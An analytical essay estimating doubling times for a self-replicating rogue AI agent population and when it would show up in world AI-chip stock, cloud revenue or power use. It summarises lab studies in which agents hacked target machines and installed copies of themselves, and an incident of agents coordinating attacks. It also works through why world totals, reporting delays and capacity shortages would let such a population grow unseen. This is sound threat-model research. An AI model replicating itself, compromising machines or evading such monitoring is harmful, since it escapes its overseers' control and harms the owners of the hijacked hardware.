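# Doubling times and the point at which a rogue AI agent population becomes visible in world compute use

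## How doubling turns one running copy into a population

A rogue AI agent is an AI agent that keeps running and acting with no person or organisation in control of it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a large language model wrapped in software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act with the tools available and observe the outcome. If a rogue agent can copy itself, and the copies can do the same, one running copy may turn into a population. That population would use the same chips and cloud services as everybody else's AI, and at first it would be far too small to notice in figures for world compute use. How long it stayed that small would depend mostly on how fast it doubled.

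As of October 2026, nobody had publicly documented a population of this kind. Sourbut (2026) wrote that month in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents had broken into outside systems and out of the environments that held them, but he still counted full escape as hypothetical. In the closest recorded case, agents at OpenAI set up a message board on the company's internal infrastructure and used it to coordinate attacks on outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents recruited other agents, which is one way for a population to grow, but OpenAI had launched these agents itself, on infrastructure it ran.

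Laboratory work has come closer. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, judge that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. Small models can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence and reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four out of five trials. Nolan also quotes an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without a login. Press coverage that autumn also described self-replication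 as yet to happen. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, wrote that an escape "could be on the horizon", and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, still treated self-replication as a future event at the end of October.

The calculation therefore assumes that a population starts and that it doubles at a given rate, and gives the time until it becomes visible. It does not estimate how likely either assumption is to hold.

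### What counts as one instance

An instance is one running copy of an agent together with the hardware it needs. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model agent populations mathematically, counting active AI systems rather than machines, processes or calls to a model. A controller with a dozen subagents counts as one unit if the whole acts as one system. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stored on a stolen disk do not count. A new system is counted only when it is running and can help to add more, and the population is all the systems that meet this test at one time.

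*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication more strictly, as setting up a complete working replica, including the weights, application code and software environment, on other machines without human supervision. Crawley and Tanaka's looser rule suits this question better, because a rogue agent that starts a different, freely downloadable model to work alongside it adds to the population just as one that copies itself does.

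Every instance needs hardware, and a rogue agent could get it in roughly three ways. It could rent computing power with money it has earned or stolen, use stolen credentials to charge the computing to somebody else's account, or run on a compromised machine without the owner's knowledge. The route affects how hard the copies are to count, because rented compute looks like ordinary income in a cloud provider's books, use of stolen credentials looks the same until the customer disputes the bill, and a compromised machine adds load without producing a sale. None of these routes is easy. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built in 2025, splits replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up a copy on new hardware and keeping it running there for a long time. The five leading models of that time succeeded at many of the components,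 but the testers did not consider them a credible threat.

Comparing a population with the world's computing power requires a common measure of hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip most widely used in AI in 2023 and 2024. Epoch divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

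The calculations that follow use the simplest convention, which is that each instance runs on one H100-equivalent. Real instances could need far more or far less. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, and at one byte per parameter their weights alone would fill the memory of over sixty H100s. At the other extreme, the Anthropic researchers ran a single instance of a 26-billion-parameter model, slowly, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. No count of AI chips would include those boxes. If an instance needs 64 H100-equivalents instead of one, the population reaches any given amount of computing power six doublings sooner, since 2^6 = 64. However, each doubling then requires 64 times as much hardware and will probably take longer.

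The population has to be measured against ordinary compute use because nobody could simply count it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, points out that a replicating agent has no single off switch once it leaves the infrastructure it started on, and for the same reason there would be no single list of its copies. Providers and analysts do have totals, and some idea of what those totals should be. The population becomes visible in a given total when it pushes that total noticeably away from what people expected. The population size at which this happens is the visibility threshold, N*. Suppose the number of busy chips in a fleet of one million normally varies by 1 per cent around the forecast. Ten thousand rogue instances, each using one chip, could go unnoticed within that variation.

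### From one instance to 16 million

Doubling depends on existing instances creating new ones. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), a paper on the growth of robot populations, distinguishes "Replicative" growth, in which existing members help to create new ones, from "Direct" growth, which does not depend on the number of existing members. A person who launches ten rogue agents a day by hand produces direct growth. The thousandth agent arrives after 100 days, and the millionth after about 274 years. Replicative growth starts more slowly but eventually produces a far larger population.

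Crawley and Tanaka write the replicative case as a balance of additions and losses. An attempt to add instances lasts a time τ on average. Each instance's attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ new instances. Over the same time the population loses a fraction μ of its members, because their money runs out, their access lapses or defenders shut them down. If the instances work independently, then

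τ × dN/dt = N × (κq − μ)

and the solution is exponential growth with a doubling time of

D = τ × ln 2 / (κq − μ).

Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Let an attempt take one day, let half of the attempts succeed, let each success add one instance, and let a tenth of all instances disappear every day. Then κq − μ is 0.4, and D is 0.693 / 0.4, or about 1.7 days. Raise the daily loss rate from 10 to 40 per cent and D goes up to 6.9 days. At 50 per cent growth stops. So the doubling time already has losses inside it, and defenders can lengthen it by shutting down instances one at a time, without knowing that a population exists. (Crawley and Tanaka's main interest is in a different case, where instances collaborate and a population may need a minimum size before it grows.)

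Once D is known, the rest is short. A population that starts with N0 instances has, after a time t,

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/D).

Put the visibility threshold N* in place of N(t), divide both sides by N0 and take the logarithm to base 2. That gives the number of doublings between the start and the threshold:

doublings needed = log2(N*/N0).

Each doubling takes a time D, so

time to visibility = D × log2(N*/N0).

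Starting from a single instance, the population grows to 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, reaching 1,024 after ten doublings and 1,048,576 after twenty. After twenty-four it reaches 16.8 million, roughly the world's total stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* first put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

| Target population | Doublings from 1 instance | D = 1 day | D = 3 days | D = 1 week | D = 1 month | D = 3 months |
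|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10 | 10 days | 30 days | 10 weeks | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 million | about 20 | 20 days | 60 days | 20 weeks | 20 months | 5 years |
| 16 million | about 24 | 24 days | 72 days | 24 weeks | 2 years | 6 years |

Zhou and Freeman expect "a doubling time of days" for a small model that spreads across household devices, so the three-day column is a reasonable starting point. Their estimate is a guess about something that does not exist yet, and it applies to hardware much weaker than an H100.

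Most of the growth comes at the end. With D at three days, a single instance takes about 72 days to become 16 million. Halfway through, after 36 days, there are 4,096 instances, or 0.02 per cent of the target. Ten days before the end, the population is only a tenth of the target.

The equation describes an average, and a lone instance may well disappear before it has added another. In the simplest random version of the example above, with half an instance added per existing instance and a tenth lost each day, a population that starts with one instance dies out one time in five. At a daily loss rate of 40 per cent, it dies out four times in five, even though the average still grows.

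### What the date is sensitive to

The threshold sits inside a logarithm and the doubling time does not. Nearly everything else follows from that.

If the true threshold N* is ten times the estimate, the population needs log2(10), or about 3.3, more doublings to reach it. With a doubling time D of three days, that takes about ten more days. An error of a factor of a hundred shifts the date by about twenty days. An analyst who doesn't know whether a provider would notice 10,000 extra instances or 100,000 can therefore still estimate when the population will become visible to within a couple of weeks, provided that D is right.

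An error in D changes the time to reach the threshold by the same proportion. If the population doubles every 30 days instead of every three, reaching 16 million copies takes 720 days, or nearly two years, instead of 72. Even a twofold error in D doubles the time, while the threshold N* would have to be wrong by a factor of 16 million to cause the same delay.

A larger starting population reduces the number of doublings needed, just as a higher threshold increases it. A population that begins with 1,000 instances, perhaps because one break-in gave access to a whole cluster of machines, skips ten doublings. It needs 14 instead of 24 to reach 16 million, which takes 42 days instead of 72 at three days per doubling. A population that starts with one instance but doubles every 1.7 days would get there about as quickly.

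All this treats D as constant, which there is little reason to expect. If D changes, the time to visibility is the sum of the separate doubling times, and the slow doublings make up most of it. Suppose the first ten doublings take a day each, while machines are easy to get, and the remaining fourteen take a month each. The total is 14 months and ten days. If the first ten took an hour each instead, the total would shrink by less than ten days. A very fast doubling time measured in a small experiment is therefore little help in predicting the date, unless there is some reason to think it would hold at 10,000 instances and at a million.

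### When the background is growing too

The world's stock of AI chips is not standing still while the population grows. What counts for visibility in a total is the population's share of it, and if the background doubles every B months, the share grows as

2^(t/D) / 2^(t/B) = 2^(t × (1/D − 1/B)).

The share therefore doubles at the rate 1/D − 1/B. With D at 3 months and B at 9 months, this is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9 of a doubling per month, or one doubling every 4.5 months. Twenty-four doublings of the share then take nine years instead of six. A nine-month background doubling time can't be relied on to hold for nine years, but any background growth makes the share take longer to double. A population with D at 12 months would grow in absolute numbers while its share of the total shrank.

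The correction is very small for a fast-growing population. When D is three days, the population's share of world compute doubles every three days and 48 minutes, and the delay adds up to less than a day over 24 doublings.

The nine-month doubling time comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported it in October 2026. It describes the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter, not the total stock. Epoch AI finds that these sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023, and that the signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025, which means it doubled every 7.6 months. Using 7.6 months instead of nine changes the 4.5 months to 5, so the choice does not matter much.

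The choice of baseline matters somewhat more. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, as distinct from its raw computing power, grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity doubles every five and a half months, and a population with D at 3 months needs between six and seven months to double its share of it. This probably overstates how much background growth slows the rise in share, since a rogue population would benefit from many of the same efficiency gains.

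### When growth runs into a ceiling

No population doubles for ever. Reachable machines run out, or money does, or accounts, and growth slows towards saturation. The standard description is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in the nineteenth century. If K is the largest population that the available resources can support, then

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/D))

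where D is now the doubling time at the very beginning. At each moment the population grows at its full exponential rate multiplied by (1 − N/K). When N is 1 per cent of K, growth runs at 99 per cent of full speed. At half of K it runs at half speed, and near K it stops.

This is why early growth looks exponential even when the population has a limit. If two populations each have 1,000 instances, but one has room for 100,000 and the other for 10 million, the first is growing at 99 per cent of its full speed and the second at 99.99 per cent. An observer could not tell from their growth so far which was which, so steady early doubling is no evidence of where the doubling will end.

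Saturation also delays visibility only slightly if the threshold N* is well below the ceiling K. The logistic population reaches a tenth of K only 0.15 of a doubling later than it would under pure exponential growth, which is eleven hours if D is three days. It reaches half of K one doubling late, and nine tenths of K 3.3 doublings late. The simple formula becomes unreliable when N* is close to K or above it. If N* is above K, the population never becomes visible in that total.

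Crawley and Tanaka's basic model has no ceiling. It holds κ constant, which assumes that computing power, credentials and recruitable systems do not become scarce. They suggest letting κ vary with N where that assumption fails. They also suggest letting the loss rate μ vary, since a larger population may be easier to detect. A rising loss rate can produce a ceiling even without a shortage of machines. In the invented example, each instance adds half an instance per day and the basic loss rate is 10 per cent. If every further 1,000 instances raise the daily loss rate by one percentage point, losses match additions at 40,000 instances. The growth curve is again exactly logistic, with K at 40,000. The population would at first double every 1.7 days, but it would level off far below a threshold of one million.

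## How many doublings until the population registers in world totals

At the end of 2025 the world's operating AI chips had the computing power of about 16 million H100s. A population holding 1 per cent of that would have 160,000 instances, which takes 17.3 doublings from one. A year later the stock is closer to 40 million, and the same share takes 18.6 doublings. Reaching 1 per cent of the world's cloud spending takes 18.5 doublings if every instance pays rent for a full quarter. A population that doubles every three days would reach any of these sizes in seven to eight weeks.

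A population that reached 1 per cent of a world total might still go unnoticed, because for most world totals 1 per cent is smaller than the errors and surprises that analysts are used to.

### The stock of AI chips

Nobody counts the world's AI chips directly. Epoch AI estimates how many the largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) have sold, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and converts the result into H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, these sales totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents. Chips take time to install, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that they start running one quarter after sale, which puts the operating stock at 16 million. A lag of two quarters would reduce it to 12 million. The evidence for the length of the lag is thin. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025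 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year that it took a matter of weeks.

A total for 2026 has to be estimated from growth rates. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. Chip designers had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by September 2025, so if Li's year ended in September 2026, the total by then was about 42 million. Quarterly sales give a similar total. Chip designers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they sold 5.0, 6.3 and 7.9 million in the next three quarters. Added to the earlier 16 million, these sales bring the total to about 39 million by September 2026.

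The world total can also be estimated from Epoch AI's *Data centers*, which covers 99 sites with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. The five largest provide about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and at that ratio all 99 would hold about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute as of 3 December 2026, which implies a total of about 37 million. This isn't an independent check, because Epoch AI calculated the 46 per cent from its own chip sales data, but it does suggest that 40 million is close to the total Epoch AI used. The 90 per cent interval for the coverage is 30 to 79 per cent, which gives a range of 22 to 57 million for the total.

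*Weekly* (2026), a newsletter on the chip industry, quotes a July 2026 New York Times article that gave a smaller figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres. That is a count of individual chips, and many newer chips do the work of two or more H100s.

If chips sold by September are running by the end of December, 40 million is a reasonable round estimate of the operating stock at the end of 2026. The table compares it with the stock a year earlier.

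| Share of operating AI compute | Instances, stock of 16 million | Doublings | Instances, stock of 40 million | Doublings | Days at D = 3 days, stock of 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 14.0 | 40,000 | 15.3 | 46 |
| 1% | 160,000 | 17.3 | 400,000 | 18.6 | 56 |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 20.6 | 4 million | 21.9 | 66 |

A year of record chip sales therefore moves each threshold by only 1.3 doublings, or four days. Uncertainty in the stock matters less. Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate, or 0.6 of a doubling.

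The amount of compute each instance needs could matter more. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes cheap models. Spread over 40 million H100-equivalents, that would be 50 agents per H100-equivalent. At that ratio, a rogue population would have 20 million instances by the time it used 1 per cent of the world's AI compute. Reaching that size would take 5.6 more doublings than if each instance needed a full H100-equivalent, which adds 17 days at three days per doubling.

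Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the stock in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the beginning of 2024. A population confined to one owner's machines would reach 1 per cent of that owner's fleet well before it reached 1 per cent of the world's. Google had roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, so a population on its machines would reach 1 per cent at 40,000 instances, after 15.3 doublings. That is two doublings, or six days, earlier than for the world's stock.

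Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, not the customer using them, so most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing appears under other companies' names. A chip rented by a rogue agent would likewise be counted in its owner's total and not shown separately.

### Cloud revenue and the price of a chip-hour

Calculating how many instances a sum of money can run requires a price for compute. A common assumption is $2 per hour for an H100, which can be roughly checked against OpenAI's spending. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the year. If OpenAI added the same amount of computing power each month, it had an average of 1.05 million H100-equivalents and paid $1.74 per hour for each. If its computing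 power grew by a constant percentage each month, the average was 0.9 million and the price was $2.03.

OpenAI is a very large customer and presumably gets a discount. The price of an hour on an AI chip also rose by about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May, which would turn $2 into $2.60. Some deals may cost much more. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one. Dividing the full sum by Colossus 1's capacity alone gives $5.70 an hour, which must be too high because the payment also covers part of the second site.

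The choice of hourly price hardly affects this calculation. Raising the price from $2 to $2.60 lowers a revenue threshold by 0.4 of a doubling, and raising it from $2 to $5.70 lowers the threshold by 1.5 doublings. At $2 an hour, an instance that runs continuously costs about $4,400 a quarter.

The world spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year before, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). One per cent of that, $1.68 billion, would rent 380,000 instances. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) gives the revenue of the three largest providers as $46 billion for Amazon Web Services (AWS), $33.2 billion for Microsoft Azure and $30.7 billion for Google Cloud.

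| Amount of money | Per quarter | Instances at $2 an hour | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a small provider with $10 million in revenue | $100,000 | 23 | 4.5 |
| 1% of AWS revenue | $460 million | 105,000 | 16.7 |
| 1% of the world market | $1.68 billion | 380,000 | 18.5 |
| AWS's average growth per quarter over the past year | $3.25 billion | 740,000 | 19.5 |
| The world market's average growth per quarter over the past year | $14.9 billion | 3.4 million | 21.7 |

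The last two rows use a laxer standard than 1 per cent. They give the population whose rent would equal a company's or a market's growth in an ordinary quarter. The average used for the world market may be too low because growth has been speeding up. If the market grew by $25 billion in its latest quarter, the matching population is 5.7 million, which takes 22.4 doublings to reach.

One per cent of the world's AI chips and 1 per cent of the cloud market both come to about 400,000 instances, but this is partly a coincidence. The cloud market also includes storage, databases and ordinary processors, and many AI chips are never rented out (Meta, for example, has no cloud division).

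The small provider reaches 1 per cent after 4.5 doublings, or two weeks, far sooner than anything else in the table. But that is only 23 chips, fewer than three standard eight-chip servers hold, and one new customer could easily rent that many. The share would have to be much larger before the provider's revenue looked odd, and the provider would notice only if the population happened to be running there. If the population were spread evenly over a hundred such providers, each would reach 1 per cent after 11 doublings, when there were 2,300 instances in all.

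All the revenue figures assume that the instances have been running, and paying, for a full quarter. In a fast-growing population most of them have not. If N instances are active at the end of the quarter, and the population began within that quarter, the total use since the start is about

N × D / ln 2

instance-days. With D at three days that is 4.3 days of rent for each instance active at the end, or about $208 instead of $4,400. To have contributed 1 per cent of the world's cloud revenue by the last day of the quarter, the population would have to stand at about 8 million. That takes 22.9 doublings, not 18.5, and 69 days, not 56. A population that doubles once a month loses only a little over one doubling in this way. Quarterly revenue is thus a particularly poor measure of the fast growth that would worry people most.

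A population on compromised machines pays no rent, so none of these revenue thresholds applies to it.

### Why world totals make a poor alarm

Epoch AI's stock estimate cannot reveal a rogue population. It counts chips that designers have sold, and running instances on installed chips doesn't change that count, even at 16 million instances. The estimate is useful for judging a population's relative size, but the population could only show up in figures for how people use the chips, and those are much sketchier.

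At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute. The rest was more than 8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI suggests possible users of it, including smaller developers, people running freely downloadable models, and systems for images, biology and robotics, but does not attempt a full breakdown. A rogue population could double nearly 23 times before it was as large as this remainder, which public figures do not itemise by user.

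Estimates of computing power are very uncertain even for a single well-known user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A population that started on one H100-equivalent would need about 20.5 doublings to reach the 1.5 million between those two figures. That gap is slightly larger than the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of, which holds 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

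Sales figures are better, but still too imprecise to reveal a small discrepancy. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia. Its *AI chip production* estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from 676,000 to 930,000. That interval, for one product line in one quarter, is about 250,000 chips wide, and a population that started on one chip would need about 18 doublings to occupy that many.

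Revenue doesn't have this problem, because companies report it to the dollar, but an analyst would still need to estimate what it would have been without the rogue population. Fast growth alone would not hide the population, since an analyst who expects 55 per cent growth can allow for it. The threshold depends on how far forecasts usually miss, and they can be very accurate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch had projected $155.1 billion of capital spending by the largest data centre owners for the first quarter of 2026, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion. If cloud revenue were that predictable, an extra 1 per cent might well stand out.

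Cloud revenue is probably less predictable than capital spending, because companies plan their capital spending and tell investors about it in advance, whereas revenue depends on what customers do. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, called the third quarter's growth "unprecedented", and it followed twelve straight quarters of rising growth rates. Growth also varied widely between providers. Google Cloud grew 103 per cent in a year, Azure 48 per cent and AWS 39 per cent. Haranas notes that SpaceX and Anthropic entered Synergy's top ten for the first time that quarter, with 3 and 2 per cent of the market. SpaceX's share is worth about $5 billion a quarter, enough to rent more than a million chips for the whole quarter at $2 an hour each.

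Ordinary growth by individual customers and suppliers causes jumps on the same scale. Press reports put Anthropic's spending on computing at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion by the third quarter. The average increase of about $3.5 billion a quarter would rent 800,000 instances, the population after 19.6 doublings. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, also by Josh You, describes a jump of about a million H100-equivalents in Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by only 65 per cent, and the rest of the gain came from a switch to a more powerful model.

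For revenue, a threshold of 1 per cent of the world market, reached after 18.5 doublings, is probably too low. A threshold equal to a full quarter's usual growth, reached after about 22, is probably too high, because analysts expect the usual growth but would wonder about twice that amount. The two thresholds are three to four doublings apart, which is about ten days at three days per doubling and more than three months at a month per doubling.

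The figures also come out late. Haranas published Synergy's third-quarter figures on 3 November, 34 days after the quarter ended. A population that doubles every three days grows about 2,600-fold in that time, so 1,000 instances on 30 September would have become 2.6 million by the time the figures came out. Growth from one instance to 16 million would take 72 days, which is less than a quarter. Chip data are even later. When Epoch AI published its estimate of the nine-month doubling time at the end of October 2026, the latest Nvidia results covered a period ending in July.

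If D is a month, these delays are no longer important. The population would take about a year and a half to reach 1 per cent of the market, and analysts would see six quarterly reports in that time. They would still have to distinguish its contribution from everyone else's.

Stewart mentions trade data suggesting that traders smuggled $3 billion worth of AI chips to China through Malaysia. At the $25,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an H100, this would be 120,000 chips, or just under 17 doublings from a single chip. Analysts can therefore find a diversion of that size in public statistics. But smuggled chips pass through customs, and every border crossing can leave a record. A program that starts on a chip already in a data centre leaves no such record, and no public body keeps statistics on what the chip is running.

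### What changes when capacity is full

Converting revenue to instances also assumes that each rogue instance brings the provider a new sale. This holds while providers have idle chips to rent, but for much of 2026 they had few.

In May, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing capacity, since new factories take years to build (CNAS 2026). In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them three- to fourfold, although the two are hard to compare directly. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand as outstripping supply.

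Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips to rent at $2 an hour each. If 90,000 are in use and a rogue population rents another 1,000, revenue rises from $180,000 to $182,000 an hour, or by 1.1 per cent. If all 100,000 are already in use, the population can get 1,000 only by displacing other customers. As long as the population pays the same price they did, the provider still earns $200,000 an hour, and its revenue would be the same even if the population took half the fleet.

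Providers may respond by raising prices. If customers reduce their use by 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in price, freeing 1,000 chips requires a price rise of about 1 per cent, to $2.02, and revenue rises with it. The population then becomes visible in revenue again, but through what other customers pay, and only once contracts come up for renewal. Other causes also push prices up, and by much more. Prices rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the same assumption about customers, a rogue population would have to take roughly a quarter of the rental supply to raise prices that much on its own.

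Displaced customers could be another signal. Some would find that the chips they wanted were unavailable, and a provider might notice that it was turning down more requests. But this happens all the time when supply is short. A shortage makes each rogue instance more harmful to other people and harder to distinguish from ordinary demand in the totals.

Chips can be sold out and still sit idle, because customers pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them, and machines stand idle for maintenance or between jobs. Epoch AI gives the average power consumption of large AI data centres as typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. Instances on compromised machines could use some of that slack without displacing other work, and would then show up only in electricity use. An outside analyst who knows only the typical range would get little help from it. In a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents,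 the difference between 60 and 80 per cent is 8 million, which a population starting on one H100-equivalent would take about 23 doublings to fill. Power is also a crude guide to computing, since idle chips draw some electricity. A data centre's operator can do far better with its own meters, but only for its own machines.

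## The view that the population would show within days

A population would have to double about every nine hours to grow from one instance to 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power in a week. Nobody has seen a rogue population do this, but agents in a laboratory have copied themselves much faster. The best evidence is Palisade's May 2026 study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in which a successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

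Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, who expects that a rogue AI will soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers. Four thousand instances would be only 0.01 per cent of the world's AI compute. Reaching 1 per cent would take another 6.6 doublings, which would take less than seven hours if the population doubled every hour.

### What Palisade measured

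Palisade's researchers put an agent on one machine and gave it a second machine to break into. They had built the target with one simple security flaw and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally have. In the prompt, they named the target and told the agent to take it over and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that turns the model into an agent. The agent then worked without human help. The researchers counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests.

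Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, or 81 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33 per cent. Qwen3.6-27B is a small model that anyone can download, and it runs on one A100, the chip Nvidia sold before the H100. The larger Qwen3.5-122B, which needs two H100s, succeeded in 19 per cent. These rates had risen quickly. Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in only 2 of 36 runs.

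The percentages exclude runs where the model refused the task. Excluding them is mostly right for a rogue agent, since an agent that refuses to copy itself doesn't start a population. But if an agent does copy itself, its copies might still refuse. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times in its first 124 runs, and a population running on a model like that would lose time to refusals as it would to any other failure.

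In the same study, Palisade set up four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. The agent copied itself to the second machine, and its copies continued the chain to the third and fourth. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of just under 54 minutes each. The last copy was working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

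However, a chain adds one machine at a time, so the count went 1, 2, 3, 4, whereas a doubling population would have gone 1, 2, 4, 8. Each machine had one target, and once it succeeded, its copy took over the work. For a population to double, the older instances must also move on to new targets. There is no obvious reason they couldn't, but the chain did not test this.

Palisade measured later hops separately with Qwen3.5-122B, starting each time from a copy that an agent had already set up. The success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first hop to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The targets differed, so this decline does not show that the copies got worse with each generation. The agents gained full control of the targets more often at the later hops (94 and 96 per cent of runs, against 64 per cent at the first), but they failed more often to install the next copy.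 The standard for success also seems to have been stricter, because in chain runs the copy had to launch the next agent too.

That stricter standard is closer to what counts as an instance here, so the lower rates may be the better guide for this model. When Palisade had the agents start the next hop without help from the test software, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs, also 6 per cent.

### From success rates to doubling times

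Suppose an attempt takes a time t and succeeds with probability q, and every instance, old or new, starts another attempt as soon as the last one ends. Each success adds one instance and nothing is lost. After one round, N instances have on average become N × (1 + q). After n rounds the population has grown by a factor of (1 + q)^n, which equals 2 when n = ln 2 / ln(1 + q). The doubling time is therefore

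D = t × ln 2 / ln(1 + q).

If every attempt succeeds, q is 1 and D equals t. Crawley and Tanaka use the same inputs in a slightly different formula, D = t × ln 2 / q. Theirs assumes that attempts end at random times, so some copies start replicating sooner, while this one assumes that every attempt lasts exactly t. For Opus 4.6, their formula gives a doubling time of 43 minutes and this one gives 58. At a success rate of 6 per cent, the two results differ by only 3 per cent.

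In the table, t is 50 minutes, the average time per successful hop in Palisade's chain according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The last column shows the time to reach 400,000 instances, or 1 per cent of the estimated stock at the end of 2026.

| Agent | Success rate | Doubling time | Time from 1 to 400,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 81% | 58 minutes | 18 hours |
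| GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 2 hours | 1.6 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first hop | 19% | 3.3 hours | 2.6 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second hop | 9% | 6.7 hours | 5.2 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | 6% | 9.9 hours | 7.7 days |

The case for fast growth is hard to dismiss because each attempt is so short. Even an agent that fails 94 times in 100 can make nearly 29 attempts a day, so its population would become visible in world compute use in little more than a week.

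Shutting down instances one by one would not help much either. To stop a population with a success rate of 6 per cent from growing, defenders would have to remove about 81 per cent of all instances every day. At Opus 4.6's rate, they would have to remove 45 per cent every 50 minutes. Palisade points out that people responding by hand could not keep up. It cites a 2024 report from the security company Mandiant in which the median organisation took ten days to detect an intrusion. In ten days, even the slowest population in the table would double 24 times and pass 16 million if nothing held it back.

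The rates are uncertain because each comes from only a few dozen runs. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 first-hop runs, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 33 per cent, so the doubling time could be between two and six hours. This uncertainty shifts the date the population would become visible by a couple of days at most.

The length of a failed attempt could matter more. The table assumes that a failure takes 50 minutes, as a success does, but Palisade's timings are for successful copies. If failures end after ten minutes, the doubling time at a 19 per cent success rate falls from 3.3 hours to 1.4. If they take two and a half hours, it rises to 7.7 hours. Long failures are plausible, since some of Palisade's runs failed when a transfer timed out. The length of failures matters much less for an agent that succeeds 81 per cent of the time, whose doubling time would be 52 minutes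 with the short failures and 66 minutes with the long ones.

### The simulator's 13,000 copies

Palisade also built a public simulator of how a population of copies would grow. According to The Decoder, it uses the measured times and success rates, assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and projects that Opus would make 13,000 copies in twelve hours. That is 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes.

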